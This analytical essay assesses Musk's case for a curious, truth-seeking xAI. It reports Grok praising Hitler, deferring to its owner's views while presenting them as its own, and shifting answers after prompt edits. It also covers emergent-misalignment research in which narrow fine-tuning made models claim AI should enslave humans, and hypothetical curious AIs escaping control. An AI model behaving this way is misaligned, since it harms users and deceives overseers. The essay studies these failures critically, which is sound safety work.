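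A curious AI can also lose interest in humanity. Alexander wrote that scientists have sometimes built colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, then gone back to less pleasant experiments once they had seen it. Musk has a partial answer. In 2026 he told Patel that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to know "where will humanity go?", and nobody can fully answer that question while people are still changing. Mowshowitz replied that the question is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere. An AI that wants to predict the future therefore has some reason to make it easier to predict.

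Musk undercut his own answer later in the same interview, when he described his theory that our universe may be a simulation. He said that whoever is running it will switch it off if it gets boring, as people do with their own simulations. In this theory, a highly intelligent observer is interested in us, but we survive only as long as we are entertaining. Musk offered it half-jokingly as a reason to keep things interesting, but it is very close to Alexander's objection.

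Alexander predicted that a maximally curious superintelligence wouldn't need living people for long. It could scan everyone, get rid of the originals as an inconvenience, and run simulations to learn the general principles of intelligent life. Most of these could be crude, like the citizens in the game SimCity, who are little more than a set of traffic preferences. A defender of Musk could say that a simulation is only as good as the data behind it, and that a careful scientist would keep real people to check it against. I find this fairly persuasive as a reason to keep some people, but not as a reason to keep eight billion of them or to let them live as they like.

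In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, consider an AI that cares about truth above everything else. They argue that it would use its limited matter and energy for whatever produces the most truth. Happy, healthy, free people spend most of their time on other things, and the AI could build laboratories and computers with the same resources. So it would have no use for people as researchers, and keeping them free would waste resources.

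Alexander was talking about an AI that studies people, while Yudkowsky and Soares were talking about one that wants as many truths as possible on any subject. Musk treats the two as one by pairing "maximally curious" with "maximally truth-seeking", and his case for humanity depends on the curiosity. The efficiency argument depends a lot on the words "above everything else". If the AI also cared about people to some degree, it might accept a small loss of truth to keep them happy. But then its care for people would protect them, and Musk argued that curiosity would be enough.

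Musk's favourite example has the same weakness. When Patel observed that humans try to understand the universe without expanding the territory of chimpanzees, Musk replied that we could have exterminated them but have made protected zones for them. But chimpanzees are endangered, and American laboratories infected them with hepatitis for decades out of sincere curiosity about the disease. The people who set up reserves and campaigned against the experiments mostly did so because they thought chimpanzees mattered, which is a moral view of the kind Musk didn't want to program into an AI.

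Musk was also promising less by 2026. In 2023 he had talked about a "pro-humanity" AI and an age of plenty. In 2026 he told Patel that he couldn't imagine people staying in charge of something vastly more intelligent than them, and that he wanted humans to be "along for the ride". Patel asked whether this made him a doomer who hoped AI would keep us around because we're interesting, and Musk said he was trying to be realistic. Seven months earlier, when he presented Grok 4, he had said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

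### Whether training can make an AI curious

Alexander thought the more basic problem was that xAI might be unable to build a curious AI even if it chose to. Around 2010, he recalled, people who worried about AI argued over which long-term goal to give it, as if a programmer could just type the goal into a file. Developers now shape AI systems largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards some behaviour and punishes other behaviour. Many different goals can lead to the same rewarded behaviour, so the rewards don't determine which one the AI learns.

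His example is an AI that gets a reward whenever it does something curious. It finds lost Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to the moons of Neptune and passes every test of curiosity its makers can think of. But perhaps it has learned to want to know where every atom in the solar system is. It would act the same way while it was weak, but once it was powerful it might empty the solar system, since an empty one is easy to know completely. Or perhaps it is curious about things that exist but not about things that don't exist yet, so it forbids people to have children.

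Yudkowsky and Soares agree that training an AI for truth-seeking doesn't make it robustly care about truth, and they cite Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 as a public failure. They also doubt that making a chatbot blunt rather than evasive will much affect what a superintelligence ends up pursuing.

Alexander accepted that every AI company has this problem, but he thought Musk's plan would make it harder to solve. A company that trains its AI to follow orders can practise on each new model, because customers already want that, whereas nobody needs a maximally curious AI for office work. Many researchers also hope to ask a slightly superhuman AI to help with alignment, and a curious one might prefer to study insects. Narrowly missing the intended goal in training could be worse too, because some of the goals closest to healthy curiosity involve vivisection. Musk would also lose control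 of a curious AI as soon as he had made it powerful, whereas an AI that follows orders can be told to stop.

xAI could reply that Grok gives it the same practice as everyone else. This is true, but it means that xAI has been practising on a different kind of system from the one in Musk's argument.

The founding team member who brought up aerospace engineers and their rockets at the launch Space said that xAI would take the same approach to safety, and understand its models in order to make them safe. If researchers could read a model's goals from its internals, they could check whether training had produced real curiosity or the version that empties the solar system. This is a better safety plan than curiosity because it would help with any goal. It would also fit with Alexander's one big concession, that understanding the universe would be a very admirable goal for an AI as long as it wasn't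 the whole alignment strategy.

Musk gave more weight to this in 2026. He told Patel that xAI was working on "debuggers" that would trace an AI's mistake or attempted deception back to its origin, down to single neurons if necessary, and he praised Anthropic's work on the same problem. When Patel asked why he wasn't already making the programme a hundred times bigger, Musk began to say that xAI had several hundred people, then broke off and explained why he prefers the word "engineer" to "researcher". But in The Verge's reporting from the same month, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, one former employee said that safety was "a dead org at xAI". The Verge's sources were anonymous and had left the company, so they may have had grievances. Musk responded that everyone's job is safety and that a separate department would be fake, without describing any safety work.

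He also told Patel that reality would keep an AI honest. An AI that designs a rocket engine has to get the physics right or the engine will explode, he said, so in future developers will train AI against reality, and nobody can fool physics. Patel replied that an AI could get the physics right and still lie to people about what it had built. Musk responded that people fool each other all the time, which is true but doesn't make a lying AI any safer.

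Patel also asked about scientists who did good physics for the Nazis and the Soviet Union. Their truth-seeking in their own field didn't make anyone want them to have more power. Musk said that a scientist stuck in such a system will do physics within it. I think this supports Patel's point, because if excellent truth-seekers can spend their careers building weapons for Hitler, truth-seeking doesn't guarantee much about what else a mind will do.

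### Whose morality

Alexander agreed with Musk that there is something creepy about building one group's morality into AI. He wrote that this is obviously bad for anyone who dislikes the values of the San Francisco professional class of 2023. Even people who like those values, he added, should worry about making them permanent, since earlier generations thought slavery was acceptable.

Making an AI curious doesn't avoid the choice, however, because someone at xAI has to decide what counts as curious behaviour and reward it. People disagree about what is worth knowing almost as much as they disagree about right and wrong. Alexander argued that Musk was trying to build an AI that would be good by itself so that he wouldn't be a dictator, but that he would still be deciding its goal and couldn't undo that decision.

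Musk's comparison also leaves out the option that Alexander preferred, an AI that follows orders. Its makers don't have to settle what is good before they build it. If Musk still wanted a maximally curious AI after thinking it over, he could order his AI to be one, and if it began dissecting people he could order it to stop. The obvious drawback is that whoever gives the orders might be a tyrant. Alexander hoped that many people would have AIs with different goals, and that governments would keep order roughly as they do today. I wouldn't call that hope much firmer than Musk's, but his approach leaves more room to correct mistakes.

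Musk himself seems to have moved towards moral instruction. He told Patel that he would tell Grok to remember its "daddy" and not to forget "to expand human consciousness", which Mowshowitz called profoundly unserious. Taken at face value, the remark means that Musk no longer trusts curiosity alone to protect humanity, and would add an explicit instruction to care about people, which is a moral value he chose.

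### The Waluigi problem

Musk's other complaint about programmed morality was that someone could reverse it. He took the name of this problem from Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, which appeared on the forum LessWrong in March 2023. Nardo defined the effect to mean that after developers train a language model to have a desirable property, it becomes easier to get the exact opposite out of it. Nardo's example was a chatbot prompted to hate croissants. A model trained on novels and web pages might continue the text with a character who really hates croissants, or with one who secretly loves them but lives under a tyranny and is waiting to rebel.

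Nardo gave three explanations and described them as versions of the same one. Rules usually appear in text near examples of people breaking them, so a rule is evidence that someone will break it. Fiction has many villains who are the hero's opposite. And a character takes a lot of description, but once it has been described, its opposite takes only a little more. If a developer has already specified politeness, honesty and a dislike of racism, a mischievous user only has to reverse those traits.

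Nardo then conjectured that long conversations tend to end with the chatbot playing the bad character, because a rude character can pretend to be polite but a sincerely polite one wouldn't be rude. As evidence, Nardo cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in early 2023 sometimes turned hostile in mid-conversation and, in the examples Nardo had seen, never turned friendly again.

The conjecture is weaker than it looks, because polite replies are evidence that a chatbot isn't playing a pretender. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it is, and that a pretender is rude in one reply out of ten. After twenty polite replies, the chance has fallen to about 0.1%, since a pretender would probably have been rude by then. However long the conversation lasts, the chance that the chatbot ever turns rude never exceeds 1%. The calculation leaves out the real problem of users who deliberately try to bring out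 the pretender. But if a model is a mixture of characters, as Nardo describes it, bad behaviour isn't inevitable.

Alexander didn't think there was much evidence for the effect. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT very hard to be anti-Nazi, and it refused when he tried to coax it into praising Hitler. He had never seen the training flip and produce a Nazi. The examples people gave him were thought experiments, or cases where the user had indirectly asked for the opposite. Another LessWrong post, *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, argues that the effect shouldn't apply to simple properties that are common in the training data, as long as their opposites are common too. Kindness and honesty seem to qualify. Cruelty, for example, is common enough on the internet that a model can learn about it without being trained to be kind.

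Alexander also asked why curiosity would not have the same problem. If teaching an AI to be good creates an evil twin, he argued, teaching it to be curious should create an incurious twin, which would prefer moon dust to cities and might sterilise the Earth to get it.

Musk had tried to answer this at the launch Space, before Alexander wrote. "There's not like not physics", he said, meaning that physics is true and has no opposite, so an AI that sticks to "hardcore reality" can't be inverted. He still liked the idea in 2026, when he told Patel that he had picked the name X partly because nobody can invert it. But he was confusing physics with an AI's attachment to physics. A developer could easily train a model to say that gravity repels. For Musk's argument to work, the model's habit of telling the truth would have to resist inversion, and that habit is a product of training.

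### Emergent misalignment

Since Alexander wrote, researchers have found something that looks more like Musk's worry. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues took language models that had already been through safety training and fine-tuned them, giving them a short extra round of training on a narrow task. The training data for OpenAI's GPT-4o was about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the model a set of eight questions unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Some answers included the claim that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

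They also ran controls, described in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work. Secure code didn't have the effect, and neither did insecure code when the conversation presented it as educational, so the bad code alone doesn't explain the result. One plausible explanation is that the model learned it was supposed to be the kind of assistant that quietly harms its users, and then behaved that way elsewhere.

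*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises later experiments in which other researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports, and got broadly misaligned models. In some cases a "rank-1" adapter, a minimal add-on that can change each layer it touches in only one direction, was enough. Emergent misalignment differs from a jailbreak, in which a user tricks a model into answering a forbidden request. An emergently misaligned model may still refuse to help with a crime but give alarming answers to an open-ended question about power.

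Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage is broad but uneven, so a model can go badly wrong on one question and hardly at all on another. They looked for a learning schedule that would teach the narrow task as well while keeping the model better aligned, but found no strong candidate. They could partly predict which questions would go wrong from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. Other researchers have had some success with a training penalty for drifting from the original model, so the spread of bad behaviour may be avoidable.

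These experiments give Musk's argument some support. A small change pushed a well-behaved model towards the opposite of several values at once, as Nardo's minus signs would suggest. Alexander's remark that it was very hard to demonstrate a Waluigi effect in real life seems less likely to be right now than it did in 2023. The experiments also support Musk's separate warning against teaching an AI to deceive people, since the assistant in the insecure-code examples was deceiving people.

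But Musk claimed that programming morality creates the danger, and these experiments caused misalignment by teaching a model to do something bad, not by teaching it to be good. Zhang and colleagues could make their predictions from the raw pre-trained model as well as from the version trained as an assistant. This hints that some of the weakness comes from the original training text, before anyone added moral lessons, though they weren't testing that question.

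The experiments also cast doubt on the idea that truth is a safer foundation. Bad medical advice consists largely of false statements about the body, and briefly training a model on it was enough to make the model behave badly on other subjects. A careless or malicious developer could train a truth-seeking AI the same way.

To test Musk's claim directly, researchers could train one copy of a model to follow a moral code and another only to be accurate and curious, then fine-tune both on the same insecure code. If the second misbehaved clearly less, that would be evidence for Musk's version of the Waluigi problem. I suspect both would misbehave in much the same way, but I'm not confident, and xAI could run the test fairly cheaply.

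## The promise that the AI would say what it believes to be true

Truthfulness is much easier to check in an AI than curiosity. Nobody can yet look inside an AI to observe motives such as curiosity, but people can compare its answers with the facts, with its other answers and with its owner's opinions. The promise also applies to the chatbots people use today, whether or not truth-seeking would make a superintelligence safe.

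### What Musk and the founders promised

Musk made the promise at the launch Space, in reply to a listener. Magzter's *Technology And The 'Truth'*, a copy of a Guardian article, names the listener as Lorusso. Lorusso asked whether Musk had started xAI because ChatGPT was "editorializing the truth", for example by answering that there are more than two genders. Musk said there was a significant danger in training an AI to be politically correct, which he described as not saying what it actually thinks is true. He said xAI had to let its AI say what it "really believes is true", and that people would criticise the company for it.

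Musk assumed that an AI giving a politically correct answer is hiding its real view, but a model trained on millions of web pages might have picked up the politically correct view from them. He was offering to let the AI speak freely, and he seems to have been confident about what it would say.

For subjective questions, Musk made the more specific promise that the AI could say what follows if you believe one thing and what follows if you believe another. Anyone can check this promise by looking at the form of an answer.

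Musk's example of a dishonest AI was HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In his telling, HAL's makers ordered it to take the crew to the monolith, an alien object, without telling them about it or their real mission. HAL concluded that it should kill the crew and deliver their bodies. Musk drew two lessons, that nobody should force an AI to lie or give it impossible objectives. The story supports the second lesson better, because the lie was dangerous when it conflicted with another order, and an honest computer with two incompatible orders might also have done something terrible.

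Musk also said that "the truth is not a popularity contest". Almost everyone once thought the sun went round the Earth, so a language model trained on the writing of that time would have said so too. He wanted xAI to ground its answers in reality. One of the founders had just described a plan to begin with mathematics, where a computer can verify a proof automatically, and then try to extend the method to "fuzzier areas" without mathematical truth. Musk also thought that Community Notes, the corrections that volunteers write on Twitter posts, would be good data for training a model to check facts, though he wasn't sure they would be enough.

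This plan is hard to apply outside mathematics. Software can check a proof without relying on anyone's opinion, but someone has to choose who or what judges a political claim. X displays a Community Note only when contributors who usually disagree have rated it helpful, which is more careful than a simple vote but still depends on raters' approval.

Musk said that xAI, as a private company, was free of the pressures that pushed Alphabet and Microsoft "in questionable directions", so its AI could give true answers that offended people. This reason to expect xAI to keep its promise stopped applying in June 2026, when SpaceX, by then xAI's owner, sold shares to the public.

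### Three things the promise could mean

Musk might have been promising accuracy, meaning that the AI's answers would agree with the facts. Testers can measure this by asking questions with settled answers and counting the mistakes. Musk also wanted the AI to aim at the truth "with acknowledged error", so testers could check whether it is right about 90% of the time when it claims to be 90% sure.

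Musk might have been promising sincerity, meaning that the AI's output matches its internal state, even when that state is mistaken. The model in his example would be sincere when it put the Earth at the centre. Researchers can test for sincerity by asking a model a question, then giving it a reason to answer differently, such as an insistent user, and seeing whether the answer changes. They can also read its reasoning trace, the working that some models write out before they answer, or train a small classifier to detect from the network's activity whether the model treats a statement as true. None of these methods is fully reliable. For example, a trace can leave out what produced the answer.

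A third possibility is independence from the owner's opinions. An AI that agrees with Musk may still be independent, because he may be right. Stronger evidence against independence would be an answer that changes after he complains, without new facts, or a model that looks up what he thinks. Musk didn't mention his own influence when he made the promise, but an AI that defers to its owner isn't saying what it believes.

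If training had instilled all of Musk's views in a model, it could be perfectly sincere without being at all independent.

### Accuracy

Grok has done well on the kind of question the founders wanted to start with. Grok 4 matched the leading models on GPQA, the science test that SpaceX cites. It also scored 73 on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis when xAI released it in July 2025. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70, according to Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. These tests measure ability on difficult problems more than truthfulness, but a model must usually get physics right to be accurate about the universe.

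On X, people mostly ask Grok less clear-cut questions, including whether a post is true. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to check and found that 84.4% had received no Community Note of any kind. Only 968 displayed a note when the researchers collected the data, and only 55 of those had displayed it before the first question to Grok. The median note appeared 7.3 hours after that question, while Grok's median reply took 59 seconds. Volunteers had also written notes vouching for 1,557 of the posts, but X never displays notes of that type, so readers can get confirmation that a post is true from Grok but not from Community Notes.

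This helps readers if the answers are right. But the figures measure speed and reach, and they would be the same if Grok had got half of the answers wrong. To measure accuracy, fact-checkers would have to grade a random sample of the 30,390 answers without knowing which came from Grok.

### The July 2025 episode

The most public failure of the promise came two years after the launch. Over the 4 July weekend in 2025, xAI changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a user's message. According to PolitiFact, xAI now told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. Fortune (2025) reported that two months earlier xAI had only warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media.

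On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without provocation. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reported that while the company was deleting the posts, Grok's account posted that "xAI is training only truth-seeking". xAI paused Grok's replies that evening, and Musk said the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

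Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. xAI said that a code update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July accidentally restored some old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. The team removed lines to see which ones mattered and blamed three, which told Grok to be unafraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values to engage the user, and to reinforce whatever was already in the thread, including hate speech.

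If xAI is right, Grok failed by conforming, repeating what the people in a single thread were saying. Musk had made the same complaint about models trained on the internet. The case also resembles his HAL example, since Grok had some instructions to seek the truth and others to be good company.

This may not be the whole explanation. Willison noticed that the line about offending politically correct people did not appear in any prompt xAI had published. TechYes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reports that the company had started publishing its prompts that May, after an unauthorised change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The published prompts were supposed to show outsiders what xAI was telling Grok to do, but in July they omitted the instructions that xAI considered most responsible. Willison also relayed a remark by another programmer,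 Ian Bicking, that changing the prompt can't push other companies' models into Nazism. Some of the fault must then lie in how xAI trained the model.

Musk seems to have agreed. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (the underlying network). Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces the post, in which he also complained that it was hard to avoid the opposite, "woke" extreme. In 2023 he had promised to let the AI say what it believes. Now he thought that many of its beliefs were garbage and that xAI needed to train a better model. This is sensible if the beliefs are false, since nobody benefits from an AI that sincerely holds Nazi views, but it means that Musk, rather than the model, decides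 what counts as true.

### Sincerity

A New York Times test gives some idea of how much Grok's answers depend on its instructions. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters used Grok's programming interface to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. They recreated older versions by giving it the system prompts xAI had used at different times. By 11 July 2025, the updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

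The test included the question Lorusso had raised at the launch. On 8 July Grok answered that there are "potentially infinite" genders, but three days later it called this idea "subjective fluff" and said there are two. Musk had promised conditional answers to subjective questions, and neither reply was conditional. A conditional answer would have said that the number depends on whether the user means biological sex or the identities people report.

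It is hard to see how both replies could be what Grok really believes. The best guide to its beliefs might be the version that xAI sells to businesses without the editorial instructions. That version gave much more neutral answers to the same 41 questions, similar to ChatGPT's or Gemini's. By that standard, the public Grok was insincere, because xAI's instructions changed what it would otherwise have said. The standard is imperfect, since a model may have no settled view on some questions, and an instruction can also correct a bias left by training. But the result is awkward for Musk, who said in 2023 that companies impose political correctness on an AI that thinks otherwise.

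The Decoder, summarising the Times, reports that on 15 July xAI restored a prompt allowing politically incorrect answers, but BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reports that xAI removed that permission. They may be describing different products, because xAI publishes prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub for both its chat assistant and the bot that answers on X.

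### Independence from Musk

In February 2025, users found a line in Grok's prompt that told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, blamed a new employee who had come from OpenAI and said Musk had not been involved. xAI removed the line once people pointed it out. Babuschkin said this showed the system working, and he had a point, since users could find the line only because xAI let them read the prompt.

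Other changes followed Musk's complaints. In June 2025 he accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix after it said that right-wing violence in America tends to be more deadly, a claim that several studies support. When the Times reporters tested the prompt of 6 July, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016. The two answers could both be true, since one side could commit more attacks and the other kill more people, but Musk had objected to a supported claim and the new emphasis suited him better.

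WUSF (2025), a Florida public radio station, reported that when a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would fix that by morning, and Grok then named low fertility rates, one of his own favourite concerns. The question is subjective, so neither answer is a factual error, and a truth-seeking AI should have said that it depends on what you value.

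The reports about Grok 4, released that July, were stranger. Data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine. Gizmodo's *Researchers Find Grok 4 Checking Elon Musk's Opinions* reports that the screen showed the caption "Considering Elon Musk's views" and that Grok consulted 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages before answering "Israel". Willison's *Grok* (2025) reports that the programmer who had noticed the missing prompt line got the same answer on his first attempt. The reasoning trace included the sentence "As Grok, I don't have personal opinions, but I'm built to seek truth." Grok then searched for Musk's stance and presented a stance as its own. If the trace is accurate, the answer was neither sincere nor independent.

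Willison thought xAI probably hadn't intended Grok to consult Musk. The prompt contained no instruction to do so, and Grok readily recited the prompt when he asked. He guessed that Grok could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and reasoned from there when a user demanded an opinion. In another user's run, Grok had searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ignored the demand for one word and produced a table of arguments on each side, close to the conditional answer Musk had promised.

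xAI accepted on 15 July that Grok had been trying to align itself with the company. It added an instruction that responses must come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A comment in the prompt, reported in The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), said that following them was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that a fix to the model itself was on the way. This is a better commitment than anything said on the subject at the launch. It names a behaviour that users can look for, though only for as long as Grok shows its searches.

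Grok can also give answers that are uncomfortable for Musk. *@GrokSet* (2026), a paper on Grok's public conversations, includes an exchange in which a user asked why Musk was silencing the opposition in Turkey. Grok replied that Musk wasn't directly supporting the government, but that X under his ownership had blocked 126 accounts, including those of opposition voices, in February 2025 to comply with legal demands. This is a single example, but it suggests that Grok is not simply a mouthpiece for Musk.

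### Political lean

The largest test of whether Musk's politics affect the model's writing looked at Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025 and its model writes. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared its biographies of 1,614 Democratic and Republican politicians with Wikipedia's. For each sentence, a classifier estimated the probability that the author supported conservatives and the probability that the author supported liberals. A biography's lean is the average difference between the two.

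In February 2026, 89% of the Republican biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, compared with 53% of the Democratic ones, whose average lean was nearly the same on both sites. Koch and Posztos also compared the biographies of 1,022 of the politicians with their voting records in Congress. The more conservative the record, the further right the biography leaned, and this increase was about twice as steep on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. They conclude that Grokipedia exaggerates politicians' positions in both directions instead of favouring a party, perhaps because the model writes about each politician as their supporters would.

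The stretching is slightly uneven. On the fitted line, a politician in the exact middle of the scale, which runs from roughly −1 to 1, still moves right, and only those left of about −0.3 move left. Wikipedia is only a point of comparison, and it has its own slant. The classifier can't distinguish an author taking sides from one describing someone's side. For example, Grokipedia calls the Ohio governor who signed an abortion ban "a longstanding pro-life advocate", which is both accurate and friendly.

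Koch and Posztos also checked whether Grokipedia favours the candidates Musk supports. The average shift to the right was 0.172 for 27 Republicans in races where his America PAC had spent at least $100,000, and 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. The difference could easily be due to chance, though the groups are too small to rule out a modest favour. This is good evidence that Musk's spending doesn't affect the biographies, but it doesn't show whether his opinions do.

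A study of the 2026 midterm elections looks much worse for Grok at first. Convovo, a research studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT recommended the Democrat in 97% of its answers, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts, while GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

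Some of the details favour Grok. It was more likely than GPT to search for both candidates, and more likely to choose a Democrat when the Republican faced a serious scandal. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that Parikh also repeated 30 of the races with web search turned off. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24, while Grok declined to choose in 27 and chose the Democrat in three. This suggests most of Grok's lean came from what it searched for and read. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of its original answers, and posts from X appeared in 41%.

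The consumer versions of both chatbots declined to recommend anyone when Convovo asked them directly. Grok's 2025 system prompt, which *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces, said that if a user tried to force a partisan answer, Grok could ignore the demand and give a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". Under that rule, Grok could have told Convovo that the choice depends on whether a voter cares more about immigration or healthcare. Every request the study sent to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens (word-sized pieces of text) that the researchers could neither read nor remove, so they couldn't tell whether the rule was still among Grok's instructions.

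## AGI around 2029: the definition and the date

Musk made two forecasts about advanced AI in July 2023. On Wednesday evening he told the congressmen that he would be surprised if digital superintelligence did not exist in roughly five or six years. On Friday evening he guessed that AGI would come around 2029, give or take a year, and said that Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, had predicted the same date. He gave no calculation for either forecast.

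### Two dates in an odd order

The superintelligence forecast, five to six years from 12 July 2023, runs from July 2028 to July 2029. The AGI forecast, 2029 give or take a year, runs from the start of 2028 to the end of 2030. The midpoint for superintelligence is therefore January 2029, about six months before the midpoint for AGI.

This is odd, because superintelligence is the harder target. Any system that reached it would also count as AGI in the usual sense, so AGI can't arrive after it. Superintelligence in July 2028 would rule out the last two and a half years of Musk's range for AGI.

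Musk most likely used "AGI" and "superintelligence" loosely. Fox Business reports that right after the Wednesday forecast he compared the future to a Netflix series, with a showdown between the West and China as the season finale and AGI as the series finale. He had been talking about superintelligence a moment earlier. On Friday a listener reminded him that he had recently called AGI possible within five years, and he didn't correct the listener. Musk may also expect superintelligence to follow AGI within months, in which case both could arrive in the same year.

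Musk's unusual definition of AGI makes the order a little less strange. At the launch Space he said that nothing should count as AGI until it has solved a fundamental question. By that rule, a machine that could outdo every living person but hadn't yet solved such a question would be a superintelligence before it was an AGI. Musk didn't suggest this, and it is probably an accident of his wording.

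News reports also differ on the wording of the Wednesday forecast. International Business Times quotes him as saying "I think it's five or six years away", while Fox Business has him saying he would be surprised if it hadn't happened by then. He may have said both. If superintelligence arrived in 2026, the International Business Times version would be wrong because it estimates the arrival date, but the Fox Business version would still hold because it only sets a latest date.

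On Friday Musk added that AGI would arrive gradually and that people would see it coming. If it does arrive gradually, there may be no single day to compare with the forecast, and a forecaster could later choose whichever milestone fell closest to the predicted date.

### Kurzweil's 2029

Kurzweil had been predicting 2029 for more than twenty years when Musk endorsed the date. The publisher's description of Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* traces it to two of his earlier books, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, the 2005 book predicted that computers would pass the Turing test "by the end of the 2020s". In this test, judges exchange written messages with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if the judges can't reliably tell which is which.

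Kurzweil also bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil (2002), *A wager on the Turing test*, explains the rules. Three judges each spend two hours interviewing the computer and each of three human competitors. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and the money goes to a charity of the winner's choice. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* gives the stake as $20,000.

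Musk took his date from Kurzweil but set a much higher standard for what had to happen by then. A machine can pass the Turing test by chatting like an ordinary person, without having discovered anything. One that could prove the Riemann hypothesis on request would have to hide that ability, or the judges would know it wasn't one of the human competitors.

Kurzweil's reasons for expecting AGI in 2029 have held up only in part. He extrapolated the exponential growth of computing power, and computing power has kept growing. But he also expected scientists to reverse-engineer the brain and copy its methods into software, citing databases of brain scans that were doubling in size about once a year. Today's chatbots instead learned from enormous amounts of text.

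In a Science Friday interview about the later book, Kurzweil kept his 2029 prediction but said AGI would probably come sooner, and that Musk was now predicting it within two years. Musk had endorsed Kurzweil's date in 2023 but switched to an earlier one by the following spring.

### The million-fold energy gap

The closest Musk came to a calculation at the launch was a comparison of power use. He said that 10 megawatts of AI chips couldn't write a better novel than a good human, who uses about 10 watts for higher thought, not counting the power that runs the rest of the body. He thought that the extra energy a transistor needs to switch, compared with a synapse, could explain two of the six orders of magnitude between these figures, which left four unexplained.

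He concluded that developers were failing to reach AGI even by brute force, and that the solution would be simpler than anyone thought. He said Tesla had learned the same lesson with self-driving cars. xAI would still use a lot of computing power, since it wasn't going to "solve AGI on a laptop", but it would need less brute force as it came to understand the problem.

The comparison is unfair because a 10-megawatt cluster can serve many users at once, while a brain works for one person. It is fairer to compare the energy each needs for learning. A brain running at 10 watts for twenty years uses about 1.75 megawatt-hours. If the cluster spent a hundred days training a model, it would use 24,000 megawatt-hours, nearly 14,000 times as much, or about four orders of magnitude more. The company can then copy the trained model as often as it likes, whereas each person has to learn from the beginning.

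Even four orders of magnitude would leave much room for better methods, so Musk's broader point still holds. But it doesn't support 2029 or any other date, because nobody knows how soon someone will find those methods. His companies built larger computers without waiting for them, and by March 2026 SpaceX's AI computers had a capacity of one gigawatt, a hundred times the figure in his example.

### Testing Musk's definition

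Musk said that humans have solved, or "substantially solved", many fundamental questions, so a computer that can't solve even one isn't as good as humans. He called this ability "one key threshold" for AGI, so a machine that has it might still lack something else AGI requires.

Almost no one would meet Musk's standard for AGI. An experienced surgeon or a good novelist has usually not solved a fundamental question, and a machine that could do both of their jobs would still not count as AGI. Musk was comparing one machine with the achievements of all humanity, which he had not done when he defined superintelligence two days earlier.

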